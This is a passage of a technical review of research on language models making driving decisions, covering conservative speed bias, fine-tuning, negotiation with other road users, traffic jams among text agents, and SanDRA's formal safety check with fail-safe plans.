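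Yet after 50,000 steps on highway-fast, the three drivers trained with Qwen's scores avoided collisions in 89, 57 and 79 percent of runs. The gap between 57 and 79 percent must come from chance, either in training or in the scores, or from a program detail that the formulas omit. A 20-point difference between two hybrids in this study may therefore mean very little.

The hybrids' results help answer the question of bias because they show that Gemma could have driven faster in the highway-fast scenes without crashing more often. On the same 100 scenes, the six hybrids trained with Gemma's scores averaged 94 percent collision-free runs, the same as Gemma, but drove at 22.0 to 24.2 m/s instead of 20.5. The learned driver's results can't show that a faster choice would have been equally safe, because it crashed more often than Gemma.

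### Newer and larger models

One objection is that models with 12 or 14 billion parameters are small. *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) tested several newer or larger models on highway-fast, using its own prompts and target speeds that went down to zero. When the models chose each action directly, none crashed. DeepSeek-v4-flash averaged 22.5 m/s, GPT-5.4 mini 20.9, Claude Haiku 4.5 20.0 and Qwen3-235B 18.8.

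These speeds are no higher than those of the small models in the earlier study, and only DeepSeek reached the 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) at which the speed reward began. Qwen3-235B drove more slowly than Qwen3-14B, though it has about 17 times as many parameters. The slowness seems to persist in stronger models, but the comparison is rough because the settings differed. The improvement in safety is harder to judge. Each model drove only ten runs of 20 seconds, and a model that succeeded in all ten could still have a true success rate as low as 72 percent. There seem to be no published tests of the largest 2026 models on this task.

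The most extreme example of the simulator's weakness comes from the same experiment. Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, averaged 2.6 m/s, about the pace of a jogger. It was counted as completing every run without a collision, although driving that slowly on a real motorway would be a serious hazard.

Qiu and Schotten also show that the wording of a prompt can affect how fast the car drives. In another version of their system, GPT-5.4 mini chose between short written predictions of what might happen after each action. When all the predictions were ordinary, the car averaged 75.4 km/h. When the researchers added predictions with a hazard, such as sudden braking ahead, and told the model to take them equally seriously, the average fell to 67.2 km/h.

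A third setting added predictions in which a nearby driver behaves badly. With the instruction to weigh everything equally, the car averaged 72.8 km/h. Without it, the model mostly ignored these predictions and the car averaged 76.3 km/h. This was the only setting with dangerously short times to collision. No setting led to a crash, but each again had only ten runs.

### Fine-tuning

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of the task. *Fine Tuning a Large Language Model for Tactical Decision Making* (Zhao and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis written with the truck maker Volvo, fine-tuned a language model for a simulated truck on a three-lane motorway. The model chose a target speed, a following distance in seconds and any lane change, and a conventional controller kept the chosen distance.

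| Model and traffic | Success before | Success after | Speed before | Speed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, three other vehicles | 88% | 100% | 19.6 m/s | 21.1 m/s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seven other vehicles | 66% | 100% | 22.3 m/s | 23.0 m/s |
| Qwen2.5-14B, three other vehicles | 97% | 100% | 23.7 m/s | 24.0 m/s |
| Qwen2.5-14B, seven other vehicles | 90% | 100% | 22.0 m/s | 21.6 m/s |

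The truck's top speed was 25 m/s and three of the four speeds rose, so these models became safer without becoming noticeably slower. This is good evidence that small models don't have to drive slowly to be safe. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved from 2 to 66 percent in light traffic but fell from 48 to 42 percent in heavier traffic.

Zhao and Wang credit much of the improvement to the controller. But the untuned models used the same controller, so it can explain why results were generally high but not why fine-tuning improved them. Some of the improvement has little to do with judging traffic. Before fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model could select a lane change to the right when the truck was already in the rightmost lane, which took the truck off the road and ended the run.

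The training examples came from a more powerful language model, not human drivers, so the thesis can't show whether training on recordings of human driving would remove a conservative bias. If the more powerful model was too cautious, the model trained on its examples could be too.

### Model choice and prompt language

If caution varies this much between models, choosing a model partly means choosing a driving style. Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B in *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Journal of Intelligent and Connected Vehicles). They wrote 1,500 variations of each of four everyday situations and divided them among the three models and three prompt languages (English, Chinese and French). The models chose between an aggressive, a neutral and a conservative option. They did not drive, even in simulation, so the study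 measures stated preferences, not driving behavior.

In the motorway merge, the car could force its way in even if others had to brake hard (aggressive), signal and see whether someone yielded (neutral), or slow down and join behind (conservative). Over all models and languages, 403 answers were aggressive, 476 neutral and 621 conservative. Bao and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influence of each factor, and estimated that using GPT-4o instead of DeepSeek or Llama raised the probability of the conservative choice by very roughly 55 percentage points.

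The ranking of the models changed with the situation. Llama had been fairly assertive towards other cars, but when prompted in English it always chose to follow a cyclist rather than overtake. When a pedestrian was near a crossing, all three models almost always chose to approach slowly and see what the person would do.

Other details in the prompt also had strong effects: rain made the models more cautious, and a passenger in a hurry made them more likely to force their way in. Giving weight to a medical emergency may be reasonable, but it could make other drivers brake hard without their agreement.

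The language of the prompt made a smaller difference. Compared with English, Chinese raised the probability of the aggressive merge by roughly 11 percentage points and French by roughly 14. French prompts also produced more assertive answers than English ones when the ego vehicle had to decide whether to let another car merge. The paper's text and table contradict each other about Chinese prompts in that situation, so the aggressive merge result is more reliable for Chinese.

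Bao and colleagues translated the prompts back into English to check whether a clumsy translation had caused the shift, for example by making the French sound more forceful. They found no difference in meaning or tone that would explain it. They suggest the cause may be that developers do most safety training in English, that models split other languages into pieces differently, or that French texts reflect a more assertive driving culture. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. A manufacturer that tests a text agent in English and sells the car in France would need to repeat the tests in French, or keep the driving prompt in English whatever language the passengers speak.

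## Can language models negotiate with other road users?

At a junction without signs or traffic lights, drivers settle who goes first within a few seconds, mostly without words. Each driver has to show what they intend to do, judge whether the other will yield, and adjust when the other responds. Bao and colleagues only asked language models what they would prefer to do at a merge, but several experiments from 2026 let the models act while other road users responded.

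### The yield-or-go game

Game theorists call this situation Chicken. Each driver would rather go first, but the worst outcome by far is that both go. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, express every outcome in seconds, including a collision, so delay and danger are on one scale. The table does the same for two cars, with invented numbers. A real crash would count as far more than 1,000 seconds, but a small figure keeps the arithmetic simple.

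| Cost in seconds (ego vehicle / other driver) | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle goes | 1,000 / 1,000 (crash) | 0 / 4 |
| Ego vehicle yields | 4 / 0 | 2 / 2 (both hesitate) |

Let p be the probability that the other driver goes. On average, the ego vehicle loses 1,000p seconds if it goes and 4p + 2(1 − p) seconds if it yields. The two are equal when p is 2/998, or about 0.2 percent. The ego vehicle should therefore go only if it is at least 99.8 percent sure that the other driver will yield, and with a realistic penalty for a crash it would have to be even surer. A car that is bad at predicting other drivers can rarely be that sure, so it has to wait almost every time.

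### Reading another driver's intentions

In *Self-Driving Negotiator*, Kumar (2026) tested how well six language models negotiate with other road users, using text descriptions of three scenes. In the first, two cars meet at a T-junction. In the second, a pedestrian either crosses or steps towards the road and stops short. In the third, the ego vehicle merges from a ramp beside a car that may or may not make room. The other road user's intention was set at the start of each run and hidden from the models, which saw only positions, speeds and recent movements. The models chose an action every half second, and each model completed 200 runs per scene.

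| Driver | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 17% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 49% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83% | 71% | 50% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 62% | 39% |
| Program that always goes | 50% | 61% | 64% |
| Short set of hand-written rules | 89% | 100% | 100% |

Two of the models clearly beat the hand-written rules at the junction, but all six did worse at merging than a program that always goes. Under the hand-written rules, the car slows down and merges behind a driver who won't make room. Kumar suggests that the models hesitated, yielded too much, or had the right idea but carried it out badly.

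DeepSeek was the best at the junction and the worst with pedestrians, where it ran out of time in 65 percent of runs. It braked for pedestrians who had no intention of crossing, then crept forward without clearing the crossing. At the junction, Mistral chose the right manoeuvre for the other driver's intention 92 percent of the time but completed only 58 percent of runs, so recognising an intention isn't enough if the timing is poor.

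In a harder version of the junction, the other car first braked as if to yield, then drove on once the ego vehicle moved. Qwen's success rate fell from 90 to 40 percent and DeepSeek's from 90 to 60, while Gemini's stayed near 100. Kumar attributes the difference to Gemini waiting for a firm commitment from the other car, while the other two models reacted to the first sign of braking. All six models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which might do better.

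### A text agent that announces its decisions

*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines intent inference with a display on the outside of the car. The system first selects the relevant vehicles. It estimates when each vehicle will reach the point where the paths cross by dividing its distance from that point by its speed. If the ego vehicle is 40 m away at 8 m/s and another car is 36 m away at 9 m/s, the ego vehicle arrives after 5 seconds and the other car after 4. A one-second difference may mean a conflict, so the system would keep the other car in the scene. It also keeps any vehicle close by along the lane.

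The system then describes the scene as objects (the vehicles), processes (what each is doing, such as slowing down 20 m before the junction) and relations (which vehicles are in conflict, and by how many seconds). A language model can use this description more easily than a list of coordinates. In a comparison of input formats, it made decisions 12.2 percentage points more accurate than raw numbers did.

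The system infers other drivers' intentions from their vehicles' movements and from explicit signals such as indicators and messages. A small trained component scores how much each vehicle's movements matter to the decision. The language model, a small version of Llama 3, interprets the signals and sorts them into the driver's style, current action and task, such as commuting or responding to an emergency. Of these three, the task counts most. The system also asks its own passenger about their plans.

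The system excludes an inferred intention from the main decision if the language model's confidence in it is below 0.7. By the table above, 0.7 is far too low a threshold for going. If the ego vehicle is only 70 percent sure that the other driver will yield, the average penalty is 300 seconds for going and 2.6 seconds for yielding. The system therefore needs another protection against a wrong guess. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) describes a more cautious design, in which a small language model sends corrections to a conventional planner and abstains when it is uncertain.

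Next, a conventional formula scores five manoeuvres: accelerate, slow down, hold speed, turn left and turn right. The score V reflects the route, safety and efficiency, with a bonus for consistency with earlier choices and a penalty for switching. The probability of manoeuvre i is exp(Vᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all five. The language model receives these probabilities with the scene and makes the final choice. In the paper's example prompt, slowing down has a probability of 48 percent and accelerating 32 percent, but the passenger has just asked to get through quickly, and the model can choose to accelerate.

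To turn the choice into a trajectory, the system generates many possible end states by multiplying the expected one by 1 plus a random number. It joins each to the current state with a smooth curve and picks the curve with the lowest score for travel time and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). As printed, the random numbers have a standard deviation of 1, so about one sample in six would turn a forward speed into a backward one. The printed score has no term for the distance to other vehicles, so safety depends mostly on which manoeuvre the language model chooses.

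Finally, the language model turns the decision into a message for the external display, such as "I am slowing down; please go ahead." If the other driver's intention is unclear, the message can be a question.

### The junction and merging tests

Dong and colleagues tested the system in a driving simulator at Tongji University. The automated car turned left across the path of an oncoming car, and the same person drove the oncoming car in every run. Both started 40 m from the centre of the junction, at 6, 8 or 10 m/s. The researchers compared the system with a planner based on game theory and with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following the car ahead. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

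The language-model system had the highest average speed at all three starting speeds. Its ride was much smoother than the IDM's and slightly rougher than the game-theory planner's. At 8 and 10 m/s, the conflict between the two cars was about 35 percent shorter than with the IDM and about 10 percent shorter than with the game-theory planner.

The gain over the IDM is unsurprising, since that formula was not designed for crossing traffic. In one 6 m/s run, the IDM slowed down until both cars were stuck. The 10 percent gain over the game-theory planner is more meaningful. Dong and colleagues count shorter conflicts as safer, but a car can also end a conflict quickly by forcing its way through. In another 6 m/s run, the game-theory planner accelerated and made the human driver brake hard, although its conflicts were generally shorter than the IDM's. The study does not report crash counts or closest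 distances, which would be better evidence of safety.

In the merging test, the system was faster than the IDM and about as fast as the game-theory planner. The test measured only average speed, so it can't show whether the merges were safe.

In a blind test with 22 volunteers, drivers met a left-turning car at the junction and guessed whether a person or the system was driving it. They were right in 57 percent of 44 tests, which is close to chance, but with so few tests the true rate could be from about 42 to 71 percent. The drivers rated the naturalness of the system's behaviour 3.9 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.1 they gave a person's.

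The system took 3.88 seconds on average to reach a decision. At 10 m/s, a car covers 39 m in that time, almost the whole distance to the centre of the junction. Dong and colleagues therefore call their work a proof of concept.

### Display or reasoning?

These tests can't separate the effect of the display from that of the reasoning. Dong and colleagues ran the language-model system only with the display on, and the other two systems had neither the display nor the reasoning. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the language model and the game-theory planner, each with and without a display, using many different drivers.

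Another experiment, *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough idea of what a display can do without a language model. Forty people in a virtual-reality simulator encountered automated cars with a light band that pulsed slowly when the car was yielding. As drivers, they came to a junction where German rules required each of three cars to wait for another. They took 15.05 seconds to enter the junction without the light and 13.79 seconds with it, 8 percent less.

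The comparison with Dong and colleagues' study is loose because the measures differ, but a display might explain much of the 10 percent gain over the game-theory planner. It is unlikely to explain the 35 percent gain over the IDM, because the game-theory planner achieved most of that gain without a display.

A display doesn't help everyone equally. Colley and colleagues found that cyclists took 20.24 seconds to enter the junction with the light and 18.84 without it, although people in all roles felt safer with it on average. A written message could take longer to understand than a light, and some people can't read it. Reasoning may still make a display more useful. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reports that a display responding to other people's inferred intentions improved safety and efficiency over conventional displays, again in virtual reality.

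### When others learn that the car will yield

An ego vehicle that always yields is easy to exploit. In the table, another driver who knows it will yield loses nothing by going and 2 seconds by yielding. If only 20 percent of drivers go at first, the ego vehicle loses an average of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 seconds per encounter. Once drivers have learned that it always yields and 90 percent go, it loses an average of 3.8 seconds. In a steady stream of traffic, it waits 20 seconds if five drivers in a row go first, which is another way the freezing robot problem can arise.

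A small risk of a crash would give the other driver a reason to yield. If the ego vehicle refused to yield in 1 percent of encounters, the other driver would lose 10 seconds on average by going and only about 2 by yielding. No manufacturer could defend a car that deliberately risks crashes to save time, even rarely. Soni and Fox therefore suggest that a milder penalty might work, such as the discomfort of having a vehicle come close.

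An experiment tested a version of this strategy with a small real vehicle, limited to 0.2 m/s, and 27 people who each crossed its path 20 times. When the vehicle and a person were about to reach the same point at the same time, the vehicle chose randomly between full and half speed, with probabilities from the game. The people behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing 3 seconds. They knew that a safety operator was on board, and those who triggered the three emergency stops said they had been testing the operator. The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yields, so it can't show how much time the strategy saves.

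*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases of drivers pulling in ahead of a Waymo robotaxi on real roads with 3,172 cases of drivers pulling in ahead of human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 m for the Waymo cars and 9.57 m for the others, and the difference remained in cases at similar speeds. The paper suggests that drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or may have learned that it brakes reliably and adjusted their idea of a safe gap.

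The evidence that drivers exploit Waymo cars is weaker than it looks. Alhuraish and colleagues report that drivers pulling in ahead of a Waymo car had a larger speed advantage than those pulling in ahead of other cars, and interpret this as a sign that they expected the Waymo car to make room. But a faster car in front is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous. Gaps under 5 m were also rarer for Waymo cars (9.1 percent against 14.4).

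People may need to recognise an automated car before they treat it differently. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes field experiments in which drivers following an automated car changed their behaviour only when they could identify it. An external display could make the car easier to identify, but if it only announced yielding, it would also show drivers that they can push in. Not all drivers would do so, since some in the case study in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) kept a greater distance from automated cars that seemed aggressive.

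Other drivers could also exploit the car by sending false messages. Dong and colleagues' system gives most weight to the other driver's task, so anyone who falsely claimed an emergency could gain priority unless something checked the claim. Probing is a safer way to discourage exploitation, because the car asserts its turn while it can still back off.

### A road full of text agents

The results so far involve one automated car at a time. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) simulated a road where language models drove every car. The simulation copied a 2008 experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, who asked 22 people to drive around a 230 m ring at about 30 km/h. Jams formed and travelled backwards around the ring, although nothing blocked the road.

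In the simulated version, 22 copies of the language model GLM-4-Flash drove with the same instructions. Every half second, each copy received its speed, the gap to the car ahead, that car's speed and brake light, and the last 5 seconds of history, and chose how much faster or slower to go. A conventional program acted as a safety layer and converted the choice into acceleration. It capped acceleration at 3 m/s² and ordinary braking at 2.5 m/s², but could brake at up to 8 m/s² when a car came too close.

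Jams formed here too. The cars averaged 5.44 m/s and kept speeding up and slowing down, while the same number of cars driven by the IDM held a steady 7.81 m/s. Jams also appeared at lower traffic densities than they do with human drivers.

Qi and Guan trace the jams to lasting differences between the agents' choices. At one moment, three cars were slowly closing gaps of 5.47, 5.21 and 5.01 m. The first two agents chose to slow by 0.1 m/s, while the third, which had the smallest gap, chose to speed up by 0.5 m/s. Such differences gradually shrink some gaps until a car brakes hard, forcing the cars behind it to brake too.

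The differences persist throughout a run, but they are not fixed traits of particular cars. None of the 22 cars consistently favoured speeding up or slowing down across five runs. Each decision introduces new variation, which the agents amplify as they respond to surrounding traffic. Making the model's word choice much less random barely helped, and neither random noise nor fixed differences between IDM cars produced comparable waves. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the agents that their speed did not need to be precise.

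A minority of text agents was enough to cause jams. With 22 cars on the ring, and IDM driving every car without an agent, jams formed in none of three runs with two agents, six of 11 with five, and all ten with six. With ten cars, no jams formed even when language models drove them all. The threshold also depends on the ring's size. When the researchers doubled both the track and the number of cars, the share of agents that had always caused jams on the small ring caused no full jam in three runs. The experiment also used only one small model, so these thresholds don't carry over to real roads.

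The agents couldn't communicate, and Qi and Guan suspect that coordination would reduce the jams. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) proposes that cars tell each other in words what they will do and why. In *MIND-CAVs* (2026), cars send their plans to a roadside computer, which resolves conflicts, and each car follows its last approved plan until the computer replies. Human drivers without such a connection couldn't take part in these negotiations.

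The safety layer affected crashes far more than the agents' reasoning. The agents considered speed, gap and closing speed before they acted, and had instructions never to hit the car ahead. With the full safety layer, there were no collisions. There were 84 with a weaker version and 7,848 with a minimal one, a count that presumably includes every moment at which two cars overlapped. These figures come from one run of each version, but all three used the same language model and prompt.

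## Can a formal check make their decisions safe?

In the ring-road simulation, the safety layer was a set of simple braking rules. A formal safety check is stricter because it rejects an action unless a computation proves it safe under stated assumptions. Lin and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built such a check into SanDRA, where a language model proposes actions. When it used worst-case predictions of other traffic, SanDRA had no collisions in simulation. But adding traffic rules to the check shortened the distance driven by 16 to 25 percent. The proof also holds only if the car sees its surroundings correctly and starts from a safe position.

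### How SanDRA checks an action

SanDRA describes the scene in text, much as DiLu does, and lists the actions that the lane layout permits. The model pairs a speed choice (keep, accelerate, slow down or stop) with a lane choice (stay, move left or move right). It returns its best three of up to 12 possible pairs, in order.

A program then translates each pair into temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things develop over time. G means "always" and F means "eventually". Stopping becomes FG in_standstill, meaning the car eventually stops and stays stopped. Changing left becomes FG in_lane(left neighbour), meaning the car eventually enters the left lane and stays in it. Because the check covers only a few seconds, both formulas depend only on the car's state at the end of that period. Accelerating in the current lane is G(a > 0.2) ∧ G in_lane(current), where a is the acceleration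 in m/s² and ∧ means "and". A car counts as being in a lane if any part of it is, so the formula for changing left holds even if only the edge of the car is over the line at the end of the period.

Engineers can add traffic rules in the same notation. SanDRA includes three from German law: keep a safe distance, don't brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. Lin and colleagues also wrote these rules into the prompt, but this made safe actions only slightly easier to find.

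Next, the program computes the reachable set, which is all the states the car could be in at each future moment. It starts from the car's current position and speed and applies every acceleration the car can produce. It deletes the states in which the car would overlap with another road user or violate the formula, then repeats this from the remaining states. If no states remain at some step, the car can't carry out the action safely and the program rejects it. SanDRA uses the first pair that passes. If all three fail, or the model doesn't answer in time, it uses a fail-safe action.

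The result depends on how the program predicts other road users' positions. A most-likely prediction gives each road user a single path, assuming constant speed in the motorway tests. A set-based prediction covers every position a road user could reach, with accelerations of up to 12 m/s² in these tests. That range extends about 15 m either side of the expected position after 1.6 seconds and could extend 54 m after 3 seconds. This growth is presumably why the motorway tests used a 3-second horizon for most-likely predictions but only 1.6 seconds for set-based ones.

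### Why the check needs a fail-safe plan

A check that looks only a short time ahead can miss a crash that is already unavoidable. In the lorry scene, suppose the model proposes to accelerate in its own lane. Even at the lowest acceleration the formula allows, the ego vehicle covers 25t + 0.1t² metres in t seconds. The lorry is 40 m ahead at 20 m/s. If it brakes at 12 m/s², it stops after 16.7 m, with its rear 56.7 m from the ego vehicle's starting point. The ego vehicle reaches that point within about 2.2 seconds. A check that looks 3 seconds ahead therefore finds an empty set and rejects the action, but one that looks 1.6 seconds ahead accepts it because the ego vehicle is then still 16 m behind the lorry. By that time the lorry has almost stopped, and the ego vehicle needs 53 m to stop.

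SanDRA closes this gap with a fail-safe plan, computed alongside the check. The plan must bring the car into a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. On a motorway, the plan could instead hand over to a cruise control that engineers have proved correct. The proof that the car always has a valid fail-safe plan is by induction. The car starts with one, and it carries out a new action only if another valid plan will exist afterwards. Otherwise it follows the plan it already has.

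In the lorry scene, the ego vehicle can stop within 52.1 m if it brakes immediately at 6 m/s², so a valid plan exists with 4.6 m to spare. If it first accelerated for 0.2 seconds, it would stop at least 57.3 m from its starting point, which is too far if the lorry has been braking hard in the meantime. A system that requires a valid plan would therefore not accelerate.

The plan is also needed because passing the check doesn't by itself prove that a safe path exists. Nobody can compute the exact reachable set of a car in general, so SanDRA treats the car as a point with limits on its acceleration and computes a slightly larger set that contains the exact one. If the larger set is empty, the exact one must be too, so a rejection is reliable as long as the predictions are right. But the exact set can be empty even when the larger one isn't, so either a planner has to find a path inside the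 set or the fail-safe plan has to be ready.

### A junction in Germany

Lin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the earlier traffic-light scene, which comes from a German town. The ego vehicle is already slowing down, with a free lane to its right and a user command to "drive faster". GPT-4o, the language model, proposed three pairs in this order:

1. accelerate and move right
2. keep speed and move right
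3. slow down and stay in lane

The check extended 2.5 seconds ahead. The first pair failed because its reachable set shrank until, at 2.4 seconds, the predicted position of the car ahead covered it completely. A 2-second check would have passed this pair. The second pair also led to a collision. The third pair passed, even with set-based prediction, and a planner found a path inside its reachable set.

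The third pair failed the check once it included the traffic rules. The ego vehicle could restore a safe distance only by braking abruptly, so no action satisfied both the distance rule and the braking rule. SanDRA therefore used its fail-safe plan and stopped the vehicle. A human driver would probably have slowed down a little late and kept driving.

### SanDRA and DiLu in motorway traffic

Lin and colleagues ran their main test in highway-env, the simulator in which Anvar and colleagues observed slow driving. The test compared SanDRA with DiLu at three combinations of lane count and traffic density. Each system completed 30 runs per combination, three from each of ten starting scenes. The table shows SanDRA's results with set-based prediction.

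| Traffic | System | Runs without a collision | Distance | Fail-safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes, lighter | DiLu | 93% | 117 m | – |
| | SanDRA, no traffic rules | 100% | 114 m | 4% |
| | SanDRA, traffic rules | 100% | 86 m | 26% |
| Four lanes, denser | DiLu | 53% | 95 m | – |
| | SanDRA, no traffic rules | 100% | 89 m | 7% |
| | SanDRA, traffic rules | 100% | 70 m | 27% |
| Five lanes, denser | DiLu | 77% | 102 m | – |
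| | SanDRA, no traffic rules | 100% | 86 m | 8% |
| | SanDRA, traffic rules | 100% | 72 m | 26% |

The distances are short because a run lasted only 30 steps of 0.2 seconds, or 6 seconds. In Wen and colleagues' own tests, DiLu had to drive for 30 seconds without crashing. If its risk of crashing were the same in every second, a success rate of 93 percent over 6 seconds would become 71 percent over 30, very close to the 70 percent they reported for a four-lane motorway. For the denser five-lane road, the same calculation gives 27 percent, and they reported 35 percent. The two studies therefore found fairly similar crash rates for DiLu. SanDRA has no published results for longer runs, and 30 runs without a crash can't rule out a substantial crash rate.

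In one scene, DiLu started close behind another car, did not account for how the gap would change as the ego vehicle braked, and hit the other car after eight steps. In the same scene, SanDRA first took a series of fail-safe actions to widen the gap before following the model's proposals.

Without traffic rules, the check reduced progress only slightly in the lighter traffic, where SanDRA drove 3 m less than DiLu, but on the five-lane road SanDRA drove 16 percent less. These distances include only runs without a collision, which slightly biases the comparison in one direction or the other. In the denser four-lane traffic, the comparison includes only 16 of DiLu's 30 runs, which may have been the easier ones.

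When the check included traffic rules, the car used a fail-safe action in about a quarter of all steps and covered 26 to 30 percent less distance than DiLu. Lin and colleagues explain that most scenes started with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it spent the first few steps braking. A quarter of a 6-second run is 1.5 seconds. If most of the braking came at the start, the share of fail-safe steps would be much lower on a long drive, but the study doesn't report when the fail-safe actions occurred.

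The check also made the car brake needlessly. DiLu broke the rule against abrupt braking in 12 to 22 percent of its steps before a collision or the end of the run. With set-based prediction and no traffic rules, SanDRA broke it in 46 to 54 percent. When the check included the rules, that share fell to between 16 and 22 percent, but much of the drop occurred because every fail-safe action was counted as justified. If each fail-safe action was a hard stop, the car still braked abruptly in more than 40 percent of its steps.

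With most-likely predictions and no traffic rules, SanDRA completed 83, 73 and 83 percent of its runs without a collision, which was worse than DiLu in the lightest traffic. With the rules, it crashed in one of 90 runs. The safe-distance rule probably helped because the extra gap made up for wrong predictions. In the remaining crash, a fail-safe action would not have helped if the car had no collision-free path left.

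The simulated brakes may also have inflated SanDRA's results. The simulator has no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin and colleagues strengthened its "slower" action, which then cut the target speed by 15 m/s with a response time of 0.6 seconds. If speed approached its target exponentially, as is usual, braking would begin at 15 / 0.6 = 25 m/s², more than twice what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. DiLu did not have this stronger braking. Testing DiLu with it, triggered by a simple distance rule, would show how many crashes the formal check prevented and how many the stronger braking prevented.

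### What the language model contributes

One check took 0.033 seconds on average, and checking all 12 pairs took less time than GPT-4o or the smaller model Qwen3 needed to answer. A car could therefore leave out the language model, check every pair and choose the fastest one that passes. SanDRA's safety guarantee comes from the check and would be the same if the model's proposals were random. The model can contribute a good order of preference among the safe actions.

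The evidence that it orders the proposals well is weak. Lin and colleagues also tested the proposals on 800 recorded scenes from urban roads. At least one of the three was safe in 99.8 percent of scenes, averaged over prompts for different driving styles. But the standard test looked only one second ahead (25 steps of 0.04 seconds), and few sensible actions lead to a certain crash within a second. Some proposals were rejected because the car had no time to complete a lane change, not because they were dangerous.

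Human drivers stayed in their lane in 98.4 percent of the same scenes. In those scenes, the model's first choice matched the driver's 40 percent of the time, and one of its three choices matched 75 percent of the time. A fixed list could have matched more often. Always proposing to keep speed and lane would have matched the driver in at least 60 percent of all scenes. Adding "slow down" and "accelerate" in the same lane would have raised this to 98 percent, because none of the drivers stopped. In the about 13 scenes where the driver changed lanes, the model's first choice almost never matched.

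Developers want a language model for unusual scenes and spoken requests, not for copying the average driver, and a fixed list can't respond to either. The motorway test included no unusual scenes, and its only request was not to change lanes too often. When asked to drive faster in the German scene, the model made two proposals that would have caused a collision.

After fine-tuning on motorway recordings, the model's first proposal was safe in over 99 percent of the urban scenes and matched human choices much more often. Some of this improvement may reflect the training data, in which drivers nearly always stayed in their lane and usually kept their speed. Running SanDRA with a fixed or random order of actions would be a simple way to measure the model's contribution, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

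The check also doesn't correct a conservative bias, because it can reject actions that are too bold but not ones that are merely too slow. Gemma never changed lanes in 300 runs, and if it supplied the proposals, the car would probably still drive at close to the lowest available speed. The car would also have to wait at the ramp in the earlier merging example, because the check uses a worst-case prediction in which no other driver makes room.

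### What the proof assumes

SanDRA's guarantee covers every behaviour of other road users that is consistent with the assumed traffic rules and physical limits, so it may not cover a driver who runs a red light. It also assumes that the ego vehicle can brake at up to 6 m/s², which may be impossible on ice, so either the operational design domain must exclude such conditions or the program must use a lower value.

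The induction also requires a safe starting point, but most of the motorway scenes began with the car closer to the one ahead than the safe-distance rule allows. Those runs had no collisions, which is encouraging experimental evidence, but the proof did not guarantee that outcome. The same problem arises on a real road whenever another car cuts in just ahead or the system takes over from a human driver who was following too closely.

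The most demanding assumption is correct perception. The highway-env simulator supplies the exact position and speed of every vehicle, but a real car has to work these out from its sensors. If it misses a pedestrian, the forbidden states won't include that pedestrian. The check would then approve a path that hits the pedestrian, and its proof would still be valid because it relies only on what the car detected.

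In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a check performs when its facts come from a model. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to extract facts from camera images, such as the colour of a traffic light or the free distance ahead. A conventional program used these facts to remove unsafe paths from the 32 that a separate driving network had proposed. Paths were unsafe if, for example, they crossed the stop line at a red light or came within half a metre of a road user. If the program removed every path, the car followed the network's original choice.

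The model often got the facts wrong. It missed about a third of red lights in real images, and in one in five real scenes it reported a clear road where the car had to stop. Its estimate of the free distance was within 2 m of the true value in about three quarters of scenes.

On a test of difficult scenes, the check raised the driving score by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. To test whether the facts caused the gain, the researchers also changed the path in the same scenes without using any facts. The check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, but the difference could be due to chance. With exact facts from maps and human labels, the difference was 3.6 points and statistically significant. Better perception seems to make the check more useful, although even exact facts brought only a modest gain.

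Wrong or overcautious limits can make a system drive worse. Jain and colleagues added a simpler check, which limited how far the car could travel, to an improved version of the driving system. The check raised the score on difficult scenes by 0.3 points, which is within the noise, and lowered it on ordinary ones by 2.0. It helped mainly where the system was already failing and made performance worse elsewhere.

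### Lighter safeguards

Several systems filter a language model's decisions with less computation and weaker guarantees. LA-RL, by Shu and colleagues, uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that stays positive as long as the car is safe. For the car ahead, h is the gap minus both a fixed distance and a term that grows with speed. The planner may let h shrink by at most 80 percent in each 0.2-second step. If h starts at 10 m, it can fall to 2 m in one step and 0.4 m in the next, but never below zero.

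In dense traffic, the planner may find no path that respects this limit. SanDRA would then use a fail-safe action, whereas LA-RL lets the planner break the limit with a penalty. This keeps the car moving, but safety is no longer guaranteed, despite the "safety guarantees" in the paper's title. On a three-lane motorway, LA-RL succeeded in 100, 98 and 84 percent of 60-second runs as traffic became denser. On wider roads, it succeeded in 97.5, 92.5 and 80 percent of 30-second runs. A failure could be a collision or the planner finding no solution.

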